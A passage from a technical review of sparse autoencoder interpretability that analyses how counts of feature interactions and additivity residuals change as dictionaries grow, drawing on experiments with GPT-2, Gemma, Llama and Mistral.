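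Now suppose that Q is also the OR of its two children, and that the output is

g = a·x_P + b·x_Q + w·x_P·x_Q

where w is the interaction between P and Q. The last term alone expands into 7 × 3 = 21 interactions: six pairs, nine triples, five groups of four and one group of five. The first two terms add another five interactions among siblings. The total is 26, and it includes every group of two or more of the five children. This happens only on a token where all five are active. On a token with one child of each parent, there is still a single interaction.

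Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, describe the same expansion for interactions between a network's inputs, which are words or image patches. They compute these interactions with the same formula, masking all other inputs. In their hypothetical example, a network recognizes sky whenever any one of many patches is blue, and this single OR rule appears as a large number of lower-order interactions.

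They regard this as a special case, and their measurements suggest that large ORs are uncommon among words. They tested three language models on ten words chosen from each of a set of sentences. The models averaged about 29, 51 and 30 interactions larger than 5% of the strongest one, although the number varied widely between sentences. An OR over all ten words would have given 1,023 terms of equal size. Sibling features may be more likely than words to form large ORs, because they resemble each other and one can more easily stand in for another.

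Counting ORs as a separate kind of term avoids most of the expansion. Li and Zhang (2023) propose this in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*. In their example, a film review calls a movie "boring and disappointing", and either adjective is enough to signal a negative opinion. Describing this takes only one OR term, but with AND terms alone it takes one for each adjective and a third for the pair to cancel the double counting. They divide the output into an AND part and an OR part, choosing the division that minimizes the total size of the terms.

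Their method would shorten the running example considerably. For features that are either present or absent, x_P·x_Q equals x_P + x_Q minus the OR of the two, so

g = (a + w)·OR(children of P) + (b + w)·OR(children of Q) − w·OR(all five children)

Three OR terms replace 31 AND terms (the 26 interactions and five separate effects), so the count for the same function depends heavily on which kinds of term the researcher allows.

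The number of interactions also depends on whether the analysis starts with every feature present or with none. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) proves that an OR interaction becomes an AND interaction if the masked and unmasked states trade places. For three children, let yᵢ be 1 when child i is deleted. Then x_P = 1 − y₁y₂y₃, so a researcher who starts with every feature present and deletes them counts one interaction, while a researcher who starts with none and adds them counts four. Starting with every feature present doesn't always give the shorter description, because it turns a true AND of three features into seven terms.

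Ma and colleagues keep or delete each feature at random, which avoids having to choose a starting point. They prove that if each feature is kept independently, the variance of g divides exactly into one part for each group of features. For an OR of n children, each kept with probability one half, all 2ⁿ − 1 parts are equal. The children's separate effects therefore explain two thirds of the variance with two children, 43% with three, and about 1% with ten.

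If the parent has ten children, a researcher might not notice its effect. The output changes only if all ten are deleted together, which happens in one of the 1,024 equally likely choices of which children to delete. A sample of 384 choices, the number Ma and colleagues used for each prompt, would not include that one about 69% of the time.

### When properties merge into one feature

Composition can remove an interaction altogether. In Leask and colleagues' example of three colours and three shapes, the small dictionary has six features and the larger one has nine, one for each combination of colour and shape. Suppose the network adds w to the output when something is both blue and square. With six features, this rule is an interaction between "blue" and "square". With nine, a single "blue square" feature fires and w is part of its separate effect, so the count falls from one to zero. Similarly,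 a rule about large blue squares changes from a three-way interaction to a pairwise one, between "large" and "blue square".

The larger dictionary still contains w, but in a different place. Writing E for a feature's separate effect,

E(blue square) − E(blue circle) − E(red square) + E(red circle) = w

This has the same form as the formula for an interaction, but the four features never fire together when each input contains one object. To find w, a researcher has to compare several prompts, rather than delete features on a single one, and must already know which features share a colour or a shape.

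Interactions with features outside the merger multiply. If Q, a feature for things on sale, interacts with "blue", it will interact with all three blue shapes in the larger dictionary, so one pair becomes three. If Q interacts with every colour and every shape, but colours don't interact with shapes, the count rises from six pairs to nine. If every colour also interacts with every shape, the count falls from 15 pairs to nine. Merging can therefore raise or lower the count, depending on how many interactions were between the merged properties.

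Merging reduces the number of active features only if few features from each group are active together. If three colour features and three shape features were active on one token, a dictionary that represented every colour-shape combination would need nine active features instead of six, and would have 36 active pairs instead of 15.

Merging can also hide interactions unrelated to the merged properties. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, considers a network with two common features and a rare one. A dictionary with three entries might use them for "only the first", "only the second" and "both", and leave out the rare feature. The interaction between the common features then becomes a separate effect of the "both" entry. Any interactions with the rare feature also disappear from the count, because its contribution stays in the reconstruction error and is never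 deleted. They would return once a larger dictionary had an entry for the rare feature.

Till suspects that features such as "the" in mathematical prose are combinations of this sort, and that the network represents the word and the kind of writing separately. If so, Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary, with only 512 features, had already merged the two. Interactions between simple properties may therefore not be visible even in a small dictionary.

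### When a narrow feature absorbs a broad one

Absorption copies a parent feature's interactions to the feature that absorbs it, and the parent keeps them too. Suppose "starts with S" interacts with Q, and the "short" feature then absorbs "starts with S". On most words that start with S, the original pair still fires. On the word "short", "starts with S" doesn't fire, but the "short" feature supplies its direction. The later layers still respond to that direction together with Q, so deleting features now reveals an interaction between "short" and Q.

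If a broad feature interacts with 20 others and 50 narrow features absorb it, the 20 interacting pairs can become as many as 1,020. This assumes that each narrow feature fires alongside all 20 partners, and that later layers respond to the direction the same way whichever feature supplies it. Chanin and colleagues deleted the "short" feature only by itself and did not measure interactions, but they warn that describing a model's behaviour may take many more features than expected.

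The copy may be hard to recognize, because it is mixed with whatever interactions the narrow feature already had. When absorption is complete, deleting "short" removes both directions at once. With the other features deleted, the new interaction is

I(short, Q) after = I(S, Q) + I(short, Q) + I(S, short, Q)

where S stands for "starts with S" and the terms on the right are the interactions before absorption. If the first two are 1.5 and −1.5 and the triple is zero, the new pair has no interaction. The old interaction between "starts with S" and "short" also disappears from the count, because the two no longer fire together, and it becomes part of the separate effect of "short".

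Partial absorption makes the count sensitive to small changes in activation. In Chanin and colleagues' toy dictionary, the parent fired at 0.22 alongside its child when the underlying broad feature's activation was 1, at 0.12 when it was 0.9, and not at all when it was 0.75. So the parent might form an active pair with Q on one input but not on a nearly identical one.

### What happens to connections between layers

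Connections through the weights multiply too, but a narrow feature also needs extra connections to distinguish it from its siblings. Suppose P has 10 incoming connections from features in an earlier layer and 20 outgoing connections to features in a later one. If three children each had all of P's connections, they would have 30 incoming and 60 outgoing connections in total. But they would all fire on the same tokens, because their inputs would be identical. Each child therefore also needs a positive connection from something that indicates its own case, or negative connections from whatever indicates its siblings' cases.

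Absorption requires negative connections of this kind. In Chanin and colleagues' proof, the encoder of the "starts with S" feature begins as u and becomes u − δv, where v is the direction for "short". The subtraction keeps the broad feature from firing on that word. If features for 50 words absorbed it, its encoder would need to subtract 50 directions, and in a transcoder each subtraction could appear as a negative connection from an earlier feature.

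Composition also needs more incoming connections, as an example in the discussion of Till's post shows. Let A and B be two earlier features, each either 0 or 1. A dictionary that merges them can have three later features, each of which outputs zero if its sum is negative:

- "A without B" computes A − B.
- "B without A" computes B − A.
- "A and B" computes A + B − 1.

Exactly one of these three features fires whenever A or B is present. Two later features that copied A and B would need one incoming connection each, while these three need two each, and two of those six connections are negative. But a rule about A and B together no longer needs an interaction, because the threshold inside the "A and B" feature has already combined them. The number of connections can therefore rise while the number of interactions falls.

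### Why the count can rise and then fall

Splitting and merging can follow one another as a dictionary grows. In the earlier example, P has three children and Q has two. Here, only one child of each parent fires at a time, each child inherits its parent's effects, and P and Q sometimes fire separately. As the dictionary grows further, it starts to add merged features such as "P₁ and Q₁". Each merged feature fires in place of the two children it combines, which removes one interacting pair.

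| Features in the dictionary | Dictionary size | Interacting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 2 | 1 |
| The five children | 5 | 6 |
| The children and three merged features | 8 | 3 |
| The children and all six merged features | 11 | 0 |

The count can take far more new features to fall than to rise. If P and Q have 100 children each, the count rises from one to 10,000 as the dictionary grows from 2 features to 200, but bringing it back to zero takes another 10,000 merged features. Researchers who train dictionaries over a limited range of sizes might therefore see only the rise, even if the count would fall at larger sizes.

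At the theoretical limit, where each data point has its own feature, only one feature is active at a time, so there are no interactions among active features. Real dictionaries are far from this limit. The largest GPT-2 dictionary that Leask and colleagues trained still had about 44 active features per token, which form about 946 pairs.

The network would still be non-additive at a count of zero, but its non-linear behaviour would now be in the separate effects, one for every data point. Reading these effects would be little different from reading a list of the network's outputs. A commenter on Till's post objects that such a dictionary has "discarded all of the structure" in the data.

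Bricken and colleagues saw features both split and merge from one dictionary size to the next, so a single increase in size can copy some interactions and remove others. The definitions alone don't determine which effect is larger, so researchers have to measure the counts in real models.

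## What happens to the counts in real models as dictionaries grow?

Leask and colleagues trained eight GPT-2 dictionaries that differ only in size, with the same layer, training text and sparsity penalty. From the smallest to the largest, the number of possible feature pairs rises about 16,000-fold, while the number of active pairs on a typical token rises by a little over half. These are counts of pairs, not interactions, but a token can't have more pairwise interactions than active pairs.

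### Pairs and triples in GPT-2

Leask and colleagues report the first two columns of this table. The other columns come from the formulas for pairs and triples, with L0 as the number of active features.

| Dictionary size | L0 | Possible pairs | Active pairs per token | Active triples per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 294,528 | 602 | 6,700 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 1.18 million | 760 | 9,500 |
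| 3,072 | 42.4 | 4.72 million | 878 | 11,800 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 18.9 million | 937 | 13,100 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 75.5 million | 942 | 13,200 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 302 million | 899 | 12,300 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 billion | 878 | 11,800 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 4.83 billion | 942 | 13,200 |

Possible triples rise from 75 million to 158 trillion, a factor of about two million, while active triples only double.

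The active pair counts are underestimates because the number of active features varies between tokens. The true average is higher by half the variance of that number. If its standard deviation were 20 in every dictionary, each pair count would be 200 higher, and the counts would rise from 802 to 1,142. If the standard deviation changed with dictionary size, the trend could be different, and we can't check this from L0 alone.

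Almost all of the growth in active pairs happens by 6,144 features. As the dictionary grows another 16-fold, the count stays between 878 and 942. If each of the 6,144 features had split into 16 children that all fired together, L0 would be about 700. The actual L0 is 44, so most of the extra features must fire in place of other features, fire rarely, or never fire. Exclusive splits, absorption and composition all fit this pattern. In the stitching experiments, adding novel features raised L0 and swapping in finer ones lowered it. These two effects seem roughly to cancel in the larger dictionaries.

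The larger dictionaries also describe more of the network, with mean squared reconstruction error falling from 2.72 to 1.14. When Leask and colleagues replaced GPT-2's activations with the smallest dictionary's reconstruction, the model kept 91.5% of the predictive performance that it loses when those activations are set to zero. With the largest dictionary, it kept 98%. Some of the 340 additional active pairs therefore probably involve information that the smallest dictionary failed to reconstruct. Deleting that dictionary's features can't reveal interactions that depend on the missing information.

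The flat L0 was measured at only one sparsity penalty. In two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B that Leask and colleagues also used, L0 falls from 43.4 to 41.5 as the size doubles from 16,384 to 32,768, so active pairs fall from about 920 to 840. Both dictionaries come from Gemma Scope, a public collection with several levels of sparsity at each size. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) used 29 dictionaries from this collection with L0 from about 20 to 200, which corresponds to a range of about 190 to 19,900 active pairs. The choice of sparsity can therefore change the number of active pairs about a hundredfold, far more than a 128-fold change in size did in GPT-2.

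### Counting over a whole text

The result is very different if a researcher lists every pair that fires together at least once in a body of text. The average pair fires together about once in 490 tokens in the smallest GPT-2 dictionary and about once in 5.1 million tokens in the largest. If activity were spread evenly, a million tokens would show all 294,528 pairs in the smallest dictionary and about 860 million pairs in the largest. The actual list would be shorter because common features account for many of the co-firings, but even 1% of 860 million is 29 times the number of pairs in the smallest dictionary.

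*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* varied dictionary size directly, using activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. With the number of active features fixed at k, the average co-firing frequency closely followed

k(k − 1) ÷ [u(u − 1)]

where u is the number of features that ever fire. With 40 active features and 16,384 in use, the average pair fires together once in about 172,000 tokens. Doubling the number in use makes that once in 688,000.

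This agreement is close to guaranteed, because the same number of active pairs is spread over more possible pairs. The strength of a pair when it does fire is more informative. In most settings, the overlap between the two features' directions and the product of their activations changed less with dictionary size than the co-firing frequency did. So the average pair becomes rarer as the dictionary grows, but it doesn't weaken to the same degree on the tokens where it appears.

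The paper multiplies these quantities into a measure called effective interference:

(dᵢ · dⱼ) × average of fᵢ(x)fⱼ(x)

This measures how much the overlap between two features' contributions lengthens or shortens the rebuilt vector. It leaves out what later layers do, so it does not measure an interaction as defined here. It is also an average over all tokens, so it falls as pairs become rarer, and a fixed threshold may exclude rare pairs that are just as strong when they fire.

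Small values can also add up. In dictionaries of 16,384 features with separately learned encoder and decoder directions, the positive and negative terms together amounted to roughly 40–50% of the average squared length of the rebuilt vector. Divided evenly among the 134 million possible pairs, that is about three billionths of the average squared length per pair. A seemingly tiny threshold could therefore remove most of the terms and a large part of their sum.

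The paper presents its comparison of sizes as an illustration, not a scaling law. Each setting had only one training run, and among dictionaries whose encoder and decoder shared the same directions, the largest reconstructed the activations less well. Retraining a dictionary at the same size also changes it. Across three runs that differed only in random starting point and token order, between 3% and 25% of features, depending on the type of dictionary, had a match in another run with a cosine similarity above 0.9, but the overall interference patterns were stable. Totals are therefore easier to compare across sizes than lists of particular pairs, which may change for reasons unrelated to size.

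### Features that never fire

The number of possible pairs also counts pairs with features that never fire. Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026) measured how many features dictionaries of different sizes actually use in *ELROND*, though in an unusual setting. They studied an image generator, which produces different pictures from the same prompt depending on the random noise it starts with. For two pictures of a monster, they calculated which small change to the numbers representing the word "monster" would move the first picture towards the second. They then trained dictionaries on 50,000 of these directions of change, with 32 active features for each.

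The smallest dictionary had 2,048 features, of which 1,497 were used, and the largest had 65,536, of which 9,228 were used. The number of used features grew about sixfold while the dictionary grew 32-fold, or roughly as the square root of dictionary size. The number of possible pairs rose about a thousandfold, from 2.1 million to 2.1 billion, but pairs in which both features were used rose only 38-fold, from 1.1 million to 42.6 million. Even the 42.6 million figure overstates how many pairs could fire together, because 50,000 examples with 496 active pairs each can contain at most 24.8 million different pairs.

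These numbers may not carry over to language models. The largest monster dictionary had more features than training examples, and many features may have gone unused because there was too little data. The 16,384-feature monster dictionary left about 73% of its features unused, while Pythia dictionaries of the same size, trained on 200 million tokens, left between 0% and 18% unused, depending on their type. Still, researchers who report the number of possible pairs should also report how many features fired, since unused features may account for a large share of the growth.

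### Features that miss their own cases

Two features can interact on a token only if both fire, so the count also depends on how reliably they fire. Tian and colleagues gave a language model 15 text snippets that activate a feature and asked it to write ten similar ones. They define the feature's sensitivity as the share of the new snippets that activate it. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 65,000 features, and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with about a million. Sensitivity also fell as dictionary size increased in seven types of smaller dictionary trained on two language models, when L0 was close to 80.

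The features seem to have failed to fire on the missed snippets when they should have. Human judges, who did not know where each snippet came from, rated 79% of the 62 missed snippets as indistinguishable from the feature's own examples, compared with 83% of genuine examples.

Lower sensitivity affects pairs more than single features. Suppose two features should both be active on a token and each misses cases independently. If each has a sensitivity of 0.93, both fire in about 86% of cases. If each has a sensitivity of 0.86, both fire in about 74%. For three features, the figures are 80% and 64%. A particular pair or triple would therefore appear in fewer of the cases where it belongs when the dictionary is larger.

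The total count doesn't necessarily go down. If a feature misses cases because another feature has absorbed them, the interaction reappears under a different pair of features, which adds to the list for the whole text. If no other feature takes over, the interaction disappears from the count. Sensitivity scores alone aren't enough to tell which has happened.

Tian and colleagues also had to leave out 51% of the features they sampled at the smaller size and 79% at the larger. They excluded features with fewer than 15 activating snippets in 2 million tokens, and features that often stopped firing when a snippet was shortened. The drop in sensitivity remained after they controlled for how often features fired, but they could check this only for features common enough to test. The test didn't cover most of the features in the million-feature dictionary.

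### Weight-based connections and their thresholds

Counts based on weights don't depend on a sample of text, but they depend heavily on thresholds. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, measured how features could affect attention in the next layer. An attention layer has several heads. Each head compares a "query" vector from one token position with "key" vectors from that position and earlier ones, to determine how much information to take from each. Liu and Deng passed every feature's decoder direction through a head's query weights to get qᵢ, and through its key weights to get kᵢ. The score between feature i as a query and feature j as a key is

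sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) ÷ √d

where d is the number of entries in each vector. A dictionary of 32,768 features has about 1.07 billion such scores for every head.

For each query feature, Liu and Deng then converted its scores with all the key features into shares that add up to one, much as attention does across token positions. They call a feature a query specialist if its ten largest shares add up to more than 0.95 in at least one head. On average across layers, 53.82% of the 16,384 features in Gemma-2-9B's dictionary were query specialists (about 8,800), compared with 9.75% of the 32,768 in Llama-3.1-8B's (about 3,200).

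This comparison can't isolate the effect of dictionary size because the models also differ. Liu and Deng explain how a larger dictionary could lower the pass rate. If a feature splits into two that always fire together, each supplying half of the original direction, each new feature's scores are half of the original's. If the key feature splits in the same way, each of the four resulting scores is a quarter of the original. A larger dictionary also divides the same total share among more key features.

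Exclusive splits can also lower the pass rate, even though they leave each score unchanged. Suppose one key feature accounts for 0.96 of a query feature's total share, and every feature in the dictionary then splits into 20 exclusive children with the same scores as their parents. For each child of the query feature, the 20 children of that key feature have shares of 0.048 each. The ten largest shares add up to 0.48, so every child of the query feature fails the test. On real text, only one of the 20 key children would fire at a time, and the network's attention would be unchanged.

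The threshold affects the result as much as the choice of model does. If ten shares need to add up to only 0.25, the pass rates become 79.73% for Gemma-2-9B and 28.83% for Llama, and the ratio between them falls from 5.5 to 2.8. Liu and Deng also looked for key hubs, which are features that receive a large average share from the ten queries that give them the most. Lowering the required average from 0.50 to 0.01 raised the proportion of hubs among Gemma-2-9B's features from 3.16% to 43.59%. Gemma-2-9B had the higher pass rate at every threshold in both tests, so the direction of the difference seems robust even though its size varies with the threshold.

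The tests do identify features that matter. When Liu and Deng deleted a query specialist, attention in the relevant head typically changed between 43 and about 2,200 times as much as when they deleted a non-specialist of similar decoder length at the same position. But this result doesn't provide a count of interactions, because a feature that fails the test can still take part in many weaker connections.

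### Weighting connections by how often they are used

A large score has no effect unless both features fire. Leaving out the layer's normalization and some constant terms, the attention score between two token positions is the sum of

fᵢ × fⱼ × sᵢⱼ

over all features i active at the query position and j active at the key position. With 100 active features at each position, only 10,000 of the 1.07 billion scores for a head enter the sum. The rest could be any size without changing the result on those tokens. Weighting each score by the average product of the two activations therefore gives a better idea of how much a connection is used, but it also ties the count to a particular body of text.

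The choice of weighting can decide whether splitting raises or lowers the count. Suppose P and Q have a score of 2, are active together in 1% of the position pairs in a text, and always fire at strength 1. The weighted value of their connection is 0.02. Now let each split into three. The children could be exclusive, with all nine combinations equally common. Or they could all fire together, each supplying a third of its parent's direction. Three reasonable rules for counting connections, each of which counts one before the split, give these results:

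| What counts as a connection | After exclusive splits | After splits into children that fire together |
|---|---|---|
| A score above 1 | 9 | 0 |
| A weighted value above 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| The fewest connections that make up 90% of the weighted total | 9 | 9 |

In an exclusive split, each of the nine connections keeps its score of 2 but is used a ninth as often. If the children fire together, each connection is used as often as before but its score drops to 0.22. Either way, each connection has a weighted value of about 0.0022, and the nine values still add up to 0.02. A connection count is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher states the threshold, the weighting, and whether the threshold was adjusted for dictionary size.

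### Diagrams of a single prompt

Ameisen and colleagues build diagrams of a model's computation that include only the features active on one prompt, which limits how large a diagram can be. With about a hundred active features at each token position, a ten-token prompt has about 1,000 active features and at most about 500,000 connections between them. Like the number of active pairs, this limit depends on L0, not on dictionary size.

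Researchers usually keep only a small part of this. They remove weak connections and often group similar features by hand, so a diagram's final size also depends on those choices. Splitting can still enlarge a diagram that is below the limit if the child features fire together. If only one child fired at a time, the number of features in each diagram would stay the same, but a large collection of diagrams would probably include more distinct features as the dictionary grew.

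### What a direct count would require

None of these comparisons counts joint effects at several dictionary sizes in the same network. The public GPT-2 dictionaries from Leask and colleagues would allow it. The dictionaries with 6,144 and 98,304 features would be especially useful because their L0 is almost the same. The larger one has 16 times as many features but only about five more active pairs per token, so a large difference in the number of interactions would have to come from the features themselves.

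A researcher could apply Ma and colleagues' deletion method to every active feature instead of only the 16 most active. A token with 44 active features would take 991 runs: one with all features present, 44 with one deleted and 946 with two deleted. A thousand tokens would take about a million runs for each dictionary, which is feasible for a model as small as GPT-2. Comparing two dictionaries would require the same tokens, output and threshold for both.

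Exclusive splits would leave the number of non-negligible interactions per token about the same, while composition would tend to lower it. A rise would be harder to interpret, because the larger dictionary has a smaller reconstruction error (1.14 against 1.63) and the extra interactions might be ones that the smaller dictionary failed to capture. To check this, a researcher could add only the novel features to the smaller dictionary and repeat the count.

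## How much of a model's behaviour depends on interactions, and does the answer depend on the features chosen?

Ma and colleagues measure the share of variation in a model's output that adding up the features' separate effects leaves unexplained. Unlike a count of interactions, this measure needs no threshold. For learned features in fairly late layers, the share is typically between 2% and 8%. It is usually larger when the same activations are divided into different pieces.

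### Fitting a sum of single effects

Ma and colleagues fit two formulas to the outputs g from their random deletions, in which each of the 16 features is equally likely to stay or go. Let xᵢ be 1 if feature i stays and 0 if it goes. Using 256 of the 384 subsets for each prompt, they find the numbers t that make the first formula fit best:

g ≈ t₀ + t₁x₁ + t₂x₂ + … + t₁₆x₁₆

The second formula adds a term tᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ for each of the 120 pairs. They then test both formulas on the other 128 subsets.

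The additivity residual of order r is the share of the variance of g that the best formula with terms of up to r features fails to explain:

Rᵣ = (mean squared error of that formula) ÷ (variance of g)

R₁ is the fraction of the variance that single effects leave unexplained, so it is zero when the effects add exactly. R₂ is the fraction still unexplained after including pairs, so R₁ − R₂ is the fraction that pairs explain.

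Let g = x₁x₂ for two features, so that the output is 1 only when both are present. The best approximation to g that only adds the features' separate effects is x₁/2 + x₂/2 − 1/4.

| Features kept | g | Best sum of single effects |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 |
| First only | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second only | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both | 1 | 0.75 |

Every prediction is wrong by 0.25, so the mean squared error is 1/16. Dividing by the variance of g, 3/16, gives R₁ = 1/3. A sum of single effects therefore explains two thirds of the variance, even though neither feature does anything without the other. A residual of 0.05 is small, but a pure two-feature interaction scores only 0.33 on the same scale.

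Ma and colleagues prove that the residual is made up entirely of interactions. If each feature stays with probability p, independently of the others, then

Rᵣ = Σ [p(1 − p)]^|B| × (average of I(B))² ÷ (variance of g), summed over every group B of more than r features

I(B) is the interaction defined earlier, averaged over the choices of which other features to keep. The proof rescales each xᵢ to have mean zero and variance one. Products of these rescaled variables for different groups are uncorrelated, so the variance of g is the sum of one part per group. The best formula of order r captures every part for groups of up to r features and none of the rest. In the example, p is 1/2 and the only interaction equals 1, so its part is 1/16 and R₁ is again 1/3.

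A residual also can't be converted into a count, because by the theorem the parts depend on squared interactions, so one pair with an interaction of 1 contributes as much as a hundred pairs with interactions of 0.1. Cancellation distorts the residual less than it distorts the value of a single pair. If a pair's interaction is +1 when a third feature is present and −1 when it is absent, the pair averages zero, but the triple has an interaction of 2. The triple then contributes 4/64 to the sum, the same as a pair whose interaction is always 1, so R₁ is unchanged and only the order of the interaction differs.

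The residual depends on how many features the researcher deletes. For g = x₁x₂ it equals (1 − p)/(1 + p), where p is the probability of keeping each feature, so it falls from 1/3 to 1/7 when p rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If either feature alone is enough to produce the output, the same change raises the residual from 1/3 to 0.6. Ma and colleagues tried p = 0.75 in nine settings, and including pairs still improved the predictions in all of them.

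### Six behaviours in three models

The main experiments used one layer each from Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. The six behaviours were copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject, choosing a gendered pronoun, recalling a fact, completing a sentence with the right one of two names, and comparing numbers. With 1,000 prompts for each of the 18 combinations of model and behaviour, the median R₁ ranged from 0.015 (the two-name task in Mistral) to 0.082 (pronouns in Llama).

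Pairs typically accounted for between 60% and 90% of R₁, but only 28% for comparing numbers in Gemma. These shares are probably too low, because the pairwise formula has 137 coefficients and only 256 subsets to fit them to. By a standard approximation for least squares, the resulting error roughly doubles the estimate of R₂. The residuals are also noisy, and estimates of R₁ typically varied by about 14% when Ma and colleagues drew new subsets for the same prompts.

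Rankings were much more stable. Rank fidelity is the correlation between the predicted and actual order of the held-out subsets, from lowest output to highest. It averaged 0.9782 with single effects alone and 0.9959 with pairs added, and it improved in all 18 settings. A researcher who only wants to know which combinations of features matter most could therefore do well without interactions. Pairs helped more at the top of the ranking, where the subset with the highest predicted output fell short of the best available subset by 2.7% of the output's range with single effects and by 0.5% with pairs.

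Adding terms to a formula might improve its predictions whatever the terms are, so Ma and colleagues also tested control formulas that replaced the 120 pairs with 120 randomly drawn triples. The pairs gave better rankings in all 18 settings. But each control formula contained only about a fifth of the 560 possible triples, while the pairwise formula contained every pair. The comparison shows that a typical pair is more useful than a typical triple, but all the triples together could still matter.

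Residuals were usually higher in earlier layers. On the name-copying task, the median R₁ fell from 0.18 at layer 8 to 0.02 at layer 24 in Mistral, and from 0.30 at layer 4 to 0.01 at layer 10 in GPT-2 Small. A change made late in the network passes through fewer non-linear steps before it reaches the output. Llama was an exception on this task, with a residual of 0.20 at layer 8 and 0.26 at layer 27. The 2–8% range therefore applies to particular layers, and a dictionary trained on an earlier layer of the same model could give a residual several times as large.

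The choice of features also matters, and Ma and colleagues chose the 16 that fire most strongly. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows how much such a choice can matter, using attention heads instead of dictionary features. On the two-name task in GPT-2 Small, one group of eleven heads includes some that normally help to produce the right name and others that take over if those fail. Deleting all eleven reduced the model's preference for the right name by 1.30, almost twice the 0.67 predicted by adding up the effects of deleting each head separately. For eleven random heads, the same sum was approximately right. If features have backups too, the 16 most active could include a feature but not its backup. The test would then never remove the backup, so it would miss the interaction between the two.

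### Adding features instead of deleting them

Steering gives a much larger residual. Ma and colleagues took 16 features, each from a different layer, that other researchers had selected to improve Llama-3.1 8B's answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. They added 1,024 combinations of the 16 directions to the model's activations and measured its accuracy on 1,400 questions. Single effects left a residual of 0.64 and gave a rank fidelity of 0.5874. Adding pairs lowered the residual to 0.39 and raised the rank fidelity to 0.7790.

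Several things could make these effects less additive. A direction added at layer 12 changes the activations that every later steering direction acts on. The scoring can also create an interaction, because accuracy records only whether each answer is right. If two directions each move the model halfway towards changing an answer, neither changes it alone, but both together do.

The size of the residual is also uncertain. A separate run with 16 features but only 384 combinations gave a residual of 0.78 instead of 0.64. Within subjects, adding pairs raised the rank fidelity for chemistry from 0.32 to 0.71 but lowered it for law from 0.51 to 0.42. It also raised the held-out residual in five of the 14 subjects. The true residual can't rise when a formula gains terms, so these increases must come from fitting too many coefficients to too few combinations.

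### Dividing the same activations differently

A residual of a few percent means little by itself, since any way of dividing the activations into 16 pieces would give some residual. Ma and colleagues therefore compared the learned features with random alternatives. They used a random rotation to mix the 16 contributions fᵢ(x)dᵢ into 16 new pieces that have the same sum and span the same subspace of the activations. The later layers are unchanged, and keeping or deleting all the new pieces has the same effect as keeping or deleting all 16 features. The two sets give different activations only when some, but not all, of the pieces are deleted.

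With three contributions v₁, v₂ and v₃, one such rotation gives

w₁ = (2v₁ + 2v₂ − v₃)/3

w₂ = (2v₂ + 2v₃ − v₁)/3

w₃ = (2v₃ + 2v₁ − v₂)/3

Suppose a later layer has one neuron for each of the three original features. Each neuron outputs its feature's strength if that is positive and 0 otherwise, and g is the sum of the three outputs. If every feature has strength 1, keeping one, two or three features gives a g of 1, 2 or 3, so the effects add and R₁ is zero. Keeping only the new piece w₁ leaves the original features at strengths of 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3, so g is 4/3. Keeping two new pieces gives 2, rather than the 8/3 we would get if their effects added, and keeping all three gives 3. The new pieces therefore interact, and R₁ is 0.032, even though the network and input are the same.

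In the language models, the learned features had a lower median residual than the rotated pieces in all 18 settings. Ma and colleagues used 100 prompts per setting and eight rotations per prompt. The gap varied widely, as these five settings show:

| Model and behaviour | R₁, learned features | R₁, rotated pieces | Prompts where learned features were lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, verb agreement | 0.0218 | 0.1196 | 100% |
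| Mistral-7B, pronouns | 0.0243 | 0.1411 | 98% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, comparing numbers | 0.0630 | 0.1776 | 100% |
| Gemma-3 4B, two names | 0.0213 | 0.0240 | 66% |
| Mistral-7B, comparing numbers | 0.0646 | 0.0656 | 54% |

The amount of interaction therefore depends on the features as well as on the network, so the choice of dictionary matters. Learned features also do not seem to be arbitrary directions, because they did better than random ones in every setting, and in all 33 combinations of model, behaviour and layer in a second comparison. If they had done no better, there would be little reason to study their interactions in particular.

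Random rotations are a weak baseline, however. Suppose one of the 16 features produces nearly all of the effect. Then g depends almost entirely on whether that feature is present, and a single term can describe this exactly, however non-linear the later layers are. A rotation spreads the feature's contribution over many pieces, so the non-linearity appears as interactions among them. Some of the gap could therefore arise because learned features have very unequal effects, which is a much weaker property than matching the units the network uses. Rotated subsets can also leave features at fractional or negative strengths that may never occur on ordinary text. A second trained dictionary would be a harder test and closer to the problem of feature splitting, because a larger dictionary can split one feature into several and change the residual that way, whereas a rotation always keeps the number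 of pieces at 16.

### The number of features and the size of the dictionary

Sixteen is also a choice. Ma and colleagues varied it from 6 to 20 at layer 17 of Gemma-3 1B, and the median R₁ rose for all three behaviours:

| Behaviour | 6 features | 10 features | 16 features | 20 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing numbers | 0.046 | 0.063 | 0.082 | 0.087 |
| Two names | 0.055 | 0.060 | 0.066 | 0.069 |
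| Copying a name | 0.021 | 0.023 | 0.030 | 0.032 |

One likely reason is that deleting half of 20 features moves the activations further from their normal state than deleting half of six. In a separate test, Ma and colleagues subtracted only half of each selected feature's contribution instead of all of it, and the residual fell in eight of nine settings. The effects of small changes are closer to additive, as expected for any smooth function.

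Using only the 16 most active features makes dictionaries harder to compare. In a dictionary with an L0 of 150, those 16 are about a tenth of the features firing on a typical token. In one with an L0 of 10, a token often has fewer than 16 active features. The limit would therefore cover very different shares of the activations in the two dictionaries, and the residuals could differ for that reason alone.

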